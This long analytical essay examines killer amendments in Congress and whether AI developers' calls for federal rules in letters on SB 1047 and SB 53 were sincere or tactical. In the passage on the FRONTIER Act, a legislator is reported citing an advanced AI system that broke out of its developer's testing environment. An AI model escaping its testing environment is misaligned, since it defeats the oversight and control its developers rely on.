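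Muskie argued from the likely results rather than trying to work out which senators belonged to which group. Some members opposed school aid unless it forced integration, and others opposed it because they feared it would. Each group's existence sustained the other, he said, and together they could defeat the bill, so the only way to pass it was to leave the issue out. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican with a long record on civil rights, proposed a simpler test. If the Senate adopted the amendment, he asked, "will the bill ever become law?" He answered by quoting Powell, who had said of his own rider, "I am confident it will kill this legislation."

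Bush replied that his amendment, unlike Powell's, wasn't mandatory. He had a point, since a milder rider might not have lost the same senators' votes. Javits's test depends on a prediction that people can dispute in good faith.

The debate is also slight evidence against the idea that members can't explain a sophisticated vote. Muskie explained his on the record in a few minutes, and his reasoning isn't hard to follow. But he was speaking to other senators, and a voter in Maine might have heard only that he had opposed a civil-rights amendment.

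### Searching the record for killer amendments

One famous case can give a misleading idea of how often amendments kill bills. *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (Wilkerson 1999) was the first systematic study of the question. Wilkerson examined 76 amendments from the 103rd and 104th Congresses (1993 to the start of 1997) that members had identified as killers. He used archival sources to trace what happened to each bill, and checked for strategic voting by comparing members' votes with their usual positions. He could not blame a bill's defeat on the amendment in any of the 76 cases.

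Members of Congress thus complained of killer amendments far more often than such amendments defeated bills. The complaint can also be a tactic, because a member who simply dislikes a stricter amendment will sound more reasonable calling it a threat to the bill. But the warnings weren't necessarily false. Some bills may have survived because a correct warning persuaded members to vote the amendment down.

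*Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (Jenkins and Munger, 2003) examines why a few killer amendments succeeded when, in theory, all of them should fail. It adds two cases from Reconstruction, after the Civil War. In one, an amendment killed a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, but the original bill came to a vote two months later. That vote gives historians direct evidence of support for the unamended bill, which they lack in the Powell case. The two additions brought the number of known successful killer amendments in congressional history to five, all concerning race.

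Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched House votes from 1953 to 2004. They started with every measure the House had defeated on a recorded final vote and removed those that didn't fit the theory.

| Stage of the search | Measures remaining |
|---|---|
| Defeated on a recorded final vote | 134 |
| Amended by a recorded vote beforehand | 26 |
| Votes divided members on more than one issue, as the theory requires | 20 |
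| Voting patterns made a killer amendment possible or likely | 8 |
| News accounts and debates supported the same conclusion | At most 5 |

The middle stages rely on NOMINATE, a statistical method that uses legislators' voting records to place them on a two-dimensional map. The first dimension runs roughly from left to right, and the second captures issues that divide the parties internally, as race did in the 1950s. Each vote has a line across the map that best separates the yeas from the nays. If the lines for the amendment and the final bill are nearly parallel, the same issue divided members both times, and the amendment probably just made the bill stronger or weaker. If the lines cross at a wide angle, a different coalition formed.

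The two lines for Powell's amendment differ by about 30 degrees, and it was the only one that the statistics alone identified as a likely killer amendment. As the researchers also expected, the map predicted members' votes less accurately on the amendment than on the final bill, because some members vote strategically on an amendment but no one has a reason to do so on the final vote.

The other probable cases are less famous, and none of them concerns race.

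- **Sugar, 1974.** Pro-labor Democrats added wage protections for field workers to a sugar bill. The chairman of the Agriculture Committee warned the House not to turn it into a social welfare program. Some Republicans then refused to support it, and it lost 175 to 209.
- **The budget resolution of 1977.** An amendment raised defense spending, and liberal Democrats abandoned the resolution. Other amendments increased the deficit, which put off Republicans.
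- **Abortion, 1983.** An amendment to a bill funding the Treasury and the Postal Service barred federal health-benefit money from paying for most abortions. Republicans had opposed the bill from the start and went on opposing it, and enough liberal Democrats left to defeat it.
- **The budget resolution of 1982.** Democrats amended a Republican alternative to move money from defense to Medicare, in the summer before an election. That broke up the coalition of Republicans and conservative Democrats behind it.

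Some of these cases are weaker than others. The 1977 resolution lost 84 to 320, and a single amendment is unlikely to have turned a winning measure into so large a defeat. The 1982 case doesn't fit the usual definition, because the amendment changed a rival version and not the main resolution. The abortion case looks strongest, because the angle between the two lines is about 90 degrees and one member said at the time that the bill would have passed with the votes of abortion-rights supporters.

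Even in the convincing cases, it is hard to show that anyone set out to kill the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins think the sponsors of the abortion and defense amendments may have cared more about changing policy and seen the bill's defeat as a welcome side effect. The sponsors of the sugar amendments presumably did want better wages for field workers.

Five cases in 52 years is about one a decade, or 4 percent of the measures that the House voted down. The true number could be somewhat higher. Before the early 1970s the House didn't record votes at the stage where it considered most amendments, so the search would miss some killer amendments from that period. Finocchiaro and Jenkins also left out the Senate, as well as amendments that pass with the extremes voting against the middle. A stricter version of an AI bill would most naturally kill it through such a vote. But two other scholars,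 Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, had looked for votes of this kind and found little sign that they were common.

All of the probable cases also date from before the mid-1980s. Since then, House leaders have allowed fewer amendments that could embarrass the majority. Senators also have fewer opportunities to offer amendments than they once did, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Filling the Amendment Tree Closed the Senate Floor* (2026). Someone who wants to stop a bill in Congress today by strengthening it may not get a chance to try on the floor.

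### How often legislators vote strategically

To pass a killer amendment that only makes a bill stricter, the bill's opponents must vote strategically for something they oppose. Supporters must also vote strategically to defeat it, so it would be useful to know how common strategic voting is.

Senators vote in alphabetical order. *Backward Induction in the Wild?* (Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby, 2018) found that those early in the alphabet broke with their party more often than those at the end, and concluded that the early voters were thinking ahead. A senator who votes early can take the position that is popular at home and leave colleagues who vote later to supply the votes the party needs.

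Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, did not find the same pattern in recent Congresses, in the House, in three state legislatures, or in the Senate when using a design better able to detect it. Zelizer also reran the original analysis and found problems that cast doubt on the result. Zelizer then compared senators' votes on some of the best-known bills of the past two decades with their voters' opinions, and found no case in which a senator both voted against constituents and cast the deciding vote.

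This research is about the order of voting and loyalty to a party, so it doesn't directly test how members treat amendments. But it removes most of the evidence that legislators routinely plan their votes several steps ahead, because there was little evidence besides the earlier result. This is mildly reassuring for AI bills. If opponents of regulation mostly vote for what they like, they will vote against a stricter amendment, and it will fail.

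If supporters also rarely vote strategically, they will be poor at defending a bill against an amendment that opponents sincerely like. Killer amendments still rarely succeed, which suggests that the necessary combination of preferences seldom occurs, or that leaders keep the dangerous amendments off the floor. We can't tell from roll calls how much each explanation contributes.

### What a company can do without a vote

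A company can't offer an amendment, vote for one or make anybody else vote. It can ask a friendly legislator to offer one, and then everything above applies. Otherwise, its praise for a stronger rule can hurt a bill only by changing what legislators do, and it could plausibly do that in three ways.

A stronger proposal could split the bill's supporters. If 16 of the 35 enthusiasts vote no to hold out for something better, the plain bill fails 49 to 51, even if no one amends it and every moderate still supports it. A developer's endorsement might persuade them to hold out by making the better law look more likely. For example, an enthusiast in a state legislature may think that passing the state bill would take the pressure off Congress. If a large developer's support convinces her that a federal law is likely enough, she may hold out for it. A tactical company would be relying on her to think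 the federal law can pass, while the company is fairly sure it can't.

I doubt this happens often. People who want strict rules for AI companies tend not to take political advice from those companies. ExxonMobil's carbon tax proposal doesn't seem to have divided supporters of cap-and-trade in 2009, if the journalist Steve Coll is right that it was irrelevant to the practical debate.

Preemption is more likely to split supporters because it adds a second issue, as Powell's amendment did. Some people who want strict safety rules also want states to keep the power to write their own. Opponents of regulation may prefer a federal bill that overrides state laws to one that doesn't, so they could sincerely vote to add a preemption clause. If the clause drove away enough safety advocates, the bill would fail, much as the school bill did in Riker's account. Public Knowledge's change of mind about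 the federal frontier bill shows that such a clause can decide whether a supporter stays. A developer that calls for a single national standard raises this second issue, whether or not it means to divide supporters.

Legislators feared their constituents on segregation and abortion, but few voters will follow an argument about whether Congress or California should set the rules for auditing AI models. Legislators therefore have more freedom on AI to reject a clause they like in order to save a bill.

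An endorsement could also defeat a bill by delaying it. State legislatures work to deadlines, and a bill that hasn't passed by the last day of the session dies, however many members support it. A request to wait for Congress, or to hold another hearing on a stronger approach, may be enough to make an unsure committee chair put off scheduling the bill, which can then fail without any member changing sides.

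Finally, an endorsement could give legislators a reason to vote against a bill. The theory of Denzau and colleagues helps explain why. In 1956 a northern Democrat would have struggled to explain a vote against desegregation. Today a legislator who dislikes a popular AI safety bill has similar trouble explaining a vote against safety. If a leading developer has called for a stronger federal law, the legislator can vote no and claim to want that law instead. An endorsement could also make things harder for the bill's author, who would face the same embarrassment as Muskie's colleagues in explaining why she is settling for less.

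A governor has even more use for such a reason, because a governor alone can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, as Gavin Newsom did with California's SB 1047. The developer then needs to influence only one person rather than divide a majority.

The problem that Krehbiel and Rivers raised about the school bill applies to each of these. A legislator who cites the stronger law while voting no may have intended to vote no all along, in which case the endorsement made the vote more comfortable but didn't change it. To show that an endorsement defeated a bill, an observer would need to know that the bill had the votes beforehand, and very few people outside the leadership see a whip count.

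Roll-call studies can't show how often endorsements succeed in these ways, because most of the damage would come before a vote or after the last one. In the three Congresses from 2017 to 2023, only about 550 Senate bills per Congress got beyond committee, out of several thousand introduced (Center for Effective Lawmaking 2024). Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge the same gap in their own search. Leaders who expect a killer amendment may never schedule the bill, or may persuade the amendment's sponsor to drop it in exchange for some other concession, and neither leaves a roll call. The rarity of killer amendments on the House floor is good evidence about that floor, but much weaker evidence about a state committee in the last week of a session or a governor's decision to sign or veto.

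## Whether the alternative was out of reach and the company knew it

A company's praise for a stronger rule can be sincere even if it gives a legislator or governor an excuse to kill a bill. The praise is tactical only if the stronger rule had little chance of passing at the time and the company knew that. Critics tend to assume both because the rule later failed.

### Estimating the odds from the evidence of the time

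In most recent Congresses, only about 2 to 4 percent of introduced bills became law under their own number. That figure understates a bill's chances a little, because leaders often fold one bill's text into a larger one, such as the annual defense bill. A proposal that nobody has drafted as a bill has almost no chance in the current session.

Committee approval helps a bill, but House leaders still decide whether it gets a vote. Legis1 noted this about a batch of bills that one committee had just approved. One of them, a press-freedom bill called the PRESS Act, had already passed the House once and stalled in the Senate. Opposition from the president is a more serious obstacle, because Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

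An observer can combine these signs roughly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bill starts with a 3 percent chance of passing. If successful bills have sponsors from both parties twice as often as failed ones, bipartisan sponsorship raises the chance to about 6 percent. If successful bills clear a committee five times as often, clearing one raises it to about 24 percent. But if presidents openly oppose successful bills only one-eighth as often as failed ones, the president's opposition lowers it to about 4 percent. The method is crude because bipartisan bills also clear committees more easily, so it partly counts the same advantage twice. It still shows how a bill can make real progress and remain unlikely to pass.

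Forecasts are also useful if one reads the question carefully. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, which copies prices from the betting exchange Kalshi, showed a 17 percent chance in early June 2026. Traders had staked only about $7,100 in total and $31 in the previous day, so one person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price. The market's rules, which Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces, require a law that restricts AI products in particular ways, such as limiting how companies train them or banning certain uses. A law that only required safety reports and audits might not count, even though a narrow ban on one use of chatbots might.

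Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* had a similar list and stood at 28 percent on an unknown date, with about $98,000 traded. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the odds in *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* were 43 percent for restrictions on deepfakes of real people but 13 percent for restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing. A developer may therefore be right to expect some AI law but have no reason to expect the one it praises.

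In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. If there were 50, and each had an independent 3 percent chance of passing, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one passed.

This evidence leaves out what happened afterward. Bills with a 30 percent chance of passing fail seven times in ten, so a bill's failure doesn't show that it was hopeless. In 2009, ExxonMobil opposed cap-and-trade by praising a carbon tax, and both policies failed. Someone who judged only by results would conclude that cap-and-trade had been as unrealistic as the tax.

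The best evidence of what the company knew is what its own people said at the time about the rule's chances of passing. Without that, one can usually assume that a company with a Washington office knew what the newspapers were reporting. The tactic could work even if the company wasn't certain that the rule would fail. In the earlier example, it worked as long as the federal law had less than a one-in-five chance of passing.

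### The carbon tax in 2009 and 2018

When Rex Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, some form of carbon price had a reasonable chance of passing, but Democrats had settled on cap-and-trade. Even a few percent seems too high an estimate of the tax's chances, and Exxon's outside adviser had already warned the company that it wasn't under consideration. This is fairly good evidence that the tax was out of reach and that Exxon knew it, though it doesn't show that Exxon would have disliked the tax.

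In 2018 the House held a recorded vote on a resolution condemning a carbon tax. It passed 229 to 180, with two members voting present, according to both LegiScan's *US HCR119* (2018) and the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Thursday, July 19, 2018 Daily Floor Review* (2018). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes* reports that seven Democrats joined 222 Republicans in favor, and six Republicans joined 174 Democrats against.

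The resolution had no legal force, and the Senate sent it to a committee. But even if all 180 members who opposed it had voted for an actual carbon tax, the tax would have lost by 49 votes, and some of them presumably didn't want a tax. Exxon pledged its $1 million to lobby for a carbon tax the same year, and it can't have expected that House to pass one. Even a fully committed supporter could have made the same pledge, though, because campaigns for unpopular policies have to start before the policies can pass.

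The 2018 vote doesn't show how likely a carbon price was to pass in 2009, when a different House approved one within six months of Tillerson's speech. Exxon lobbyist Keith McCoy said in 2021 that a carbon tax wouldn't happen, but his remark doesn't show what Tillerson expected twelve years earlier.

### Federal AI law at three dates

In August 2024, when OpenAI was asking California to leave frontier safety to Congress, anyone could see that no bill with binding rules for frontier developers was close to a floor vote. An election was three months away, and every pending bill would die in January. Washington had shown some interest. The Biden administration had asked for legislation, and a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. ABC News later reported that there was little follow-up, but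 nobody could have known that in August. OpenAI could reasonably have hoped for a federal law within a few years, but it can hardly have expected one that session.

Developers had an actual bill to support once three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. One of the six, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, said the country needed a bill that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Another, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

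Industry leaders also seemed more ready for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan within five weeks. All three wanted outside testing before release and a single American body to set standards, but they disagreed about how much power the government should have.

The new bill still faced large obstacles. House Democrats had rejected the sponsors' June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House referred the new bill to two committees, either of which could hold it up, and Congress had about five months left, with an election in the middle.

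In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more oversight, but the odds of a law passing by the end of December probably fell anyway. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, ABC News reported, so Trump's opposition could keep a bill from reaching a House vote as well as threaten it with a veto. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told ABC News.

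The strictest ideas weren't ready for a vote. Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying in October that the company's proposals for slowing AI development were so new that it was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Amodei's November essay offered only an outline.

The midterms then improved the prospects for 2027. The incoming Democratic majorities can schedule votes that Johnson would not, but Trump can still veto what they pass, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

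These are rough guesses, using only what people knew at each date:

| Date | Chance of a binding federal frontier law before that Congress ended | Chance within about two years |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Under 3% | 10–15% |
| July 2026 | 5–10% | 20–35% |
| Early December 2026 | About 1% | 25–40% |

Someone else could reasonably halve or double most of these figures. The gap between the columns is harder to dispute, and it means a company can honestly call a federal law likely while knowing that none will pass before the state bill dies.

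### How the odds change what "this belongs in federal law" means

A company that tells a state legislature "this belongs in federal law" may be sincere or tactical. The federal law's odds of passing help show which kinds of company would have reason to say it. The next table reuses the earlier invented figures. The type 1 company values the federal law at 100 and the state bill at 40, and can get only one. The type 3 company would lose 10 from the state bill and 50 from the federal law, and can stop the state bill by praising the federal one.

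| Company's own estimate that Congress will act | Type 1: should it hold out for Congress? | Type 3: does the tactic benefit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No, holding out is worth 5 and the state bill 40 | Yes, it expects to lose 2.5 instead of 10 |
| 30% | No, holding out is worth 30 and the state bill 40 | No, it expects to lose 15 instead of 10 |
| 50% | Yes, holding out is worth 50 and the state bill 40 | No, it expects to lose 25 instead of 10 |

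A type 2 company, which wants the federal law but thinks the state bill is worse than nothing, would fight the state bill however likely the federal law was to pass. So the sentence probably comes from a type 2 or type 3 company when the federal law has a 5 percent chance of passing, and from a type 1 or type 2 company when it has a 50 percent chance.

OpenAI's 2024 letter belongs near the top of the table. Unless the company was far more optimistic about Congress than the evidence justified, it wasn't willing to accept SB 1047 as a second choice to a federal law. The low odds of a federal law don't show whether OpenAI disliked that particular bill or wanted no binding law at all. If OpenAI, Google or Meta told a state legislature in early 2027 that it preferred a federal law, the claim would be harder to dismiss, because a company that secretly didn't want one would be taking a serious risk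 by asking for it.

The sentence also leaves out a date. A developer that thinks Congress will probably act by 2029 could support a state law that applies until a federal one takes effect. If it rejects even that, it has some objection to the state rules other than that they come from a state.

### Support that depends on rivals or China

Some endorsements depend on an event that no legislature controls. A developer might say that it would slow down if its rivals or China did. It risks little by promising this when the condition is unlikely to be met, but the promise may still be sincere, since a company that slows down alone can lose its market without making anyone safer.

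The developers' statements in September 2026 were less conditional than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do whatever anyone else did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which would need government help for legal reasons. The third was for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei said the steps didn't have to happen strictly in order, so China's refusal wouldn't excuse a company from the first two.

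Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. OpenAI therefore can't use the common excuse that it has to wait for either. But TechRadar's opinion piece *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* said on September 16 that nobody had specified which model would arrive later as a result. Anthropic has since reported a six-week delay to its next training run.

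Amodei's position on stopping AI development altogether is less clear. Constantin wrote in July that Amodei had urged a coordinated pause. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He may mean that he would accept a pause if everyone joined and others could verify it, but doesn't think anyone can arrange one. But "undesirable" would be an odd word for a pause he would accept. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

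None of the five large developers appears to have endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The act would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to the magazine Reason, and Amodei rejects a pause in his essay. Developers who only wanted to praise a law that could not pass could have endorsed this one. Their silence suggests that they choose proposals they could accept as law, or at least ones that wouldn't frighten their investors.

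People also disagree about whether China has to join. *America First*, a newsletter post, says only the United States can currently produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting in the United States and moving to an international arrangement if feasible, the earlier the better. If either is right, a developer that insists on China's agreement first may be demanding something its safety plan doesn't need.

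Companies and governments can also end up waiting for each other, so that nothing happens even if everyone would like an agreement. The Center for American Progress warned before a US–China meeting in September that key groups might not engage with the idea of slowing down until Washington or Beijing treated it as at least a possibility. The White House has since taken steps toward an incident hotline with China, according to Amodei, so the chance of cooperation can change.

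A legislature can do something about these conditions. A law that binds every American developer would also bind a company's American rivals, so a company that says it would slow down if they did has little reason to oppose the law on those grounds. Congress can't make China join, but it could write a limit on the pace of AI development that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has accepted a similar one. A developer whose only objection is China should be able to support that bill now. Amodei thinks the most feasible part of a global agreement is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and that a limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be much harder to achieve.

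### Whether an endorsement can make a proposal possible

One objection to estimating a proposal's odds is that powerful companies can change them. In 2007 a national carbon price looked more realistic after BP, Alcoa and other large companies called for one. Their coalition's draft became the model for the House bill. A company that endorsed only proposals likely to pass would never help an unpopular idea gain support.

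This is a good objection to treating low odds as proof of a tactic. It also means the relevant odds are those after the endorsement, because a tactical company needs the stronger rule to stay unlikely even with its support. If OpenAI's support raised the chance of a federal law from 10 to 25 percent, the tactic in the earlier example would lose money, because 25 percent is above the one-in-five limit.

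It is less clear how much endorsements have helped in practice. Exxon's support had no visible effect on the carbon tax's prospects in the nine years before the House condemned the tax. The developers' appeals in September 2026 didn't get a bill to the House floor, and the election probably improved the prospects of a federal law more than any essay did. The example of embedded evaluators is more encouraging. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and by the end of November a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, as Amodei's second essay notes. An accord isn't a statute, and the White House may have had its own reasons, but the idea spread quickly for one that began as a company's proposal.

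### "It can't pass" as a lobbying claim

A company can also understate a bill's chances to get a weaker bill. Amodei says the original SB 1047 could never have become law, but an amended version passed both chambers of California's legislature before Governor Newsom vetoed it.

The veto makes his claim more plausible, because a governor who rejected the amended bill would probably have rejected a stricter one. But it doesn't prove the claim, because the large developers' opposition was part of what made a veto likely. When companies fighting a bill say it can't pass, they are partly predicting that their own opposition will succeed. Anthropic wasn't leading the opposition, but it did want changes to the bill, and the claim that the original had no chance supports its decision to ask for them.

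A pessimistic forecast can also come true because people believe it. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators would vote for a strict bill if they thought it could pass, but 10 of them won't take a political risk for a bill they expect to fail. If a respected company convinces those 10 that the bill will fail, it loses 45 to 55, and nobody can then show that the forecast was wrong.

Opinions about what is possible also change quickly. In June 2026, in the essay that introduced Anthropic's framework, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had so far concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because these "felt like all that was possible". The framework called for mandatory testing and the power to block a release. AI's progress may have changed what legislators would accept, or the company may have been too pessimistic before. Legislators who had dropped an audit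 clause a year earlier because they were told it could not pass would never learn whether that advice had been right at the time.

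## What AI developers did when a safety bill could pass

Congress has never held a final vote on a frontier safety bill, but since 2024 three state legislatures have passed four: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Developers that wanted a federal law had to decide how to respond to each state bill, which might become law first. Their letters and testimony on these bills are the best public record of their fallback positions.

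### The letters against SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that an Assembly committee considered in June 2024 was much stricter than any state law on frontier AI now in force. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, and from 2028 it would also have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before release. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called these requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

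The state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, so it had a real chance. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic demands on companies that release their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google claimed the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, and Microsoft sent its own long letter, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI, which had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, was also working against the bill, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

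OpenAI stated its opposition in a letter to Senator Wiener on August 21, a week before the Assembly voted. OpenAI (2024) said that it supported the bill's aim of safe development, but that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness that the federal government should handle. It suggested that states could regulate hiring bias and deepfakes, or help to build data centers.

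OpenAI named three federal bills it had endorsed, but it didn't describe a stronger rule that it wanted instead. One bill would have given congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, one would have widened access to AI research resources, and one would have paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a frontier developer to do anything.

Wiener replied the same day that the letter didn't criticize "a single provision of the bill", PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. He said he was only asking developers to do the safety evaluations they had already publicly promised, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He was mostly right about the letter. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but its objection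 was that a state would be in charge. It asked for no amendments and gave no conditions for dropping its opposition.

Because a federal law was so unlikely that year, the letter fits type 2 or type 3 and almost rules out type 1. OpenAI's choice of federal bills makes it somewhat more likely to be type 3, a company that prefers no law, because a type 2 company has a stronger rule in mind and OpenAI didn't point to one. OpenAI may also have wanted a light federal law, in which case it was requesting a weaker substitute.

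Google, Meta and Microsoft didn't behave like type 1 companies either. But their reported objections were to the bill itself and included no praise for a stronger rule, so there was no such support to judge as sincere or tactical.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Accounts of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 differ. When the bill passed, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed the company as a supporter. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form".

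In that first letter, dated July 23 and headed "support if amended", Anthropic (2024) proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety plan but not prescribe its contents. If a poor plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes, and said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some.

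Wiener had already said he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, and on August 15 the committee approved an amended bill. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the result, using the company's second letter and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill by August 21 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone, but another agency received some of its powers |
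| Before any harm, act only against missing plans, false statements and imminent danger | Narrower powers, but the attorney general could still seek court orders in advance |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in liability | Included |
| Exempt developers that make cheap modifications to a large model | Included, with a $10 million cutoff |
| Drop identity checks on cloud-computing customers | Checks still there |
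| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Short deadline still there |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Broad protections still there |

Most of these requests would have weakened the bill by removing a regulator and much of the state's power to act before anybody got hurt. But Anthropic made them openly and gave its reasons, so legislators could judge them.

The second letter went to Governor Newsom on August 21, the same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought its benefits likely outweighed its costs, but said it wasn't certain. It then listed what it liked and disliked about the bill, but didn't ask Newsom to sign it.

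Anthropic refused to support the original bill, then leaned toward the amended one. Its position in late August was qualified support rather than opposition.

The two companies also drew opposite conclusions from the same point about federal action. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said that national security risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level. But it worried that action by Congress "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time", and saw this as a reason for California to act. OpenAI didn't say what should happen if Congress failed to act.

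Anthropic's letter fits type 1. If the company meant what it wrote, it preferred the amended bill to no bill, which rules out types 2 and 3. A skeptic can object that the praise risked little. Amodei has since said that Anthropic expected a veto unless at least one large developer supported the bill or stayed neutral, so in August it had reason to think the bill it was mildly praising would fail. But Anthropic wasn't using the praise to fight another bill, and if it had wanted SB 1047 to fail, it could have pointed to its unmet requests and withheld support. The letter is decent evidence for type 1, and would have been better evidence if it had ended by asking the governor to sign the bill.

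OpenAI and Meta still opposed the bill after it was amended. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the committee vote, and Meta repeated its own after the bill had cleared the legislature, as CalMatters (2024) reported. In July Anthropic had blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety. If that was right, dropping some of them should have won over at least one developer. Either these two companies objected to something closer to the core of the bill, such as liability, or they wanted more changes than the half of Anthropic's amendments that was adopted.

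The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's bill history. Governor Newsom then vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

It is hard to credit OpenAI's letter with the veto. In the part of his veto message that legislative staff later quoted, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI systems behave. He didn't say in that passage that the subject should be left to Congress. He also had political cover without OpenAI, because Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill.

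### SB 53 and the offer to comply elsewhere

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required much less than SB 1047. Developers had to publish their safety plans, but the bill set no standard for what the plans contained. They also had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "light-touch approach", and the Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0.

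The bill closely resembled Anthropic's proposal of July 2024. It required developers to publish plans but didn't prescribe their contents, banned false statements and set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But it left out liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The committee added yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final version left those out too. The law firm Akerman noted that neither the California nor the New York law has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own plan.

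In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily let a federal institute review their models should be protected from state rules on frontier model security. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025). The proposal would have replaced mandatory state rules with voluntary federal testing for these developers.

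On August 11, while SB 53 was in the Assembly, Lehane (2025) made Newsom a similar offer in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had either signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with the federal testing center. Under its own proposal, it could therefore have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

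Lehane had reasonable arguments for this. He wrote that the European code already imposed similar requirements, and a company can fairly object to doing the same paperwork twice. He also argued that federal testers can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. But the purpose of SB 53 was to make developers publish information, and an agreement to let the federal government test a model needn't require them to publish anything.

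The letter never mentions SB 53, which has allowed people to describe OpenAI's position in incompatible ways. According to a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, OpenAI and Meta didn't publicly oppose the bill. Press reports a year later said that OpenAI had fought it, but by then Lehane was writing that OpenAI "has supported" it. The company does support the law now, but in August 2025 it was asking for a way to satisfy the state through commitments it had already made to others. In its summary of the letter, the company added that it had consistently argued for federal guidelines (OpenAI, 2025).

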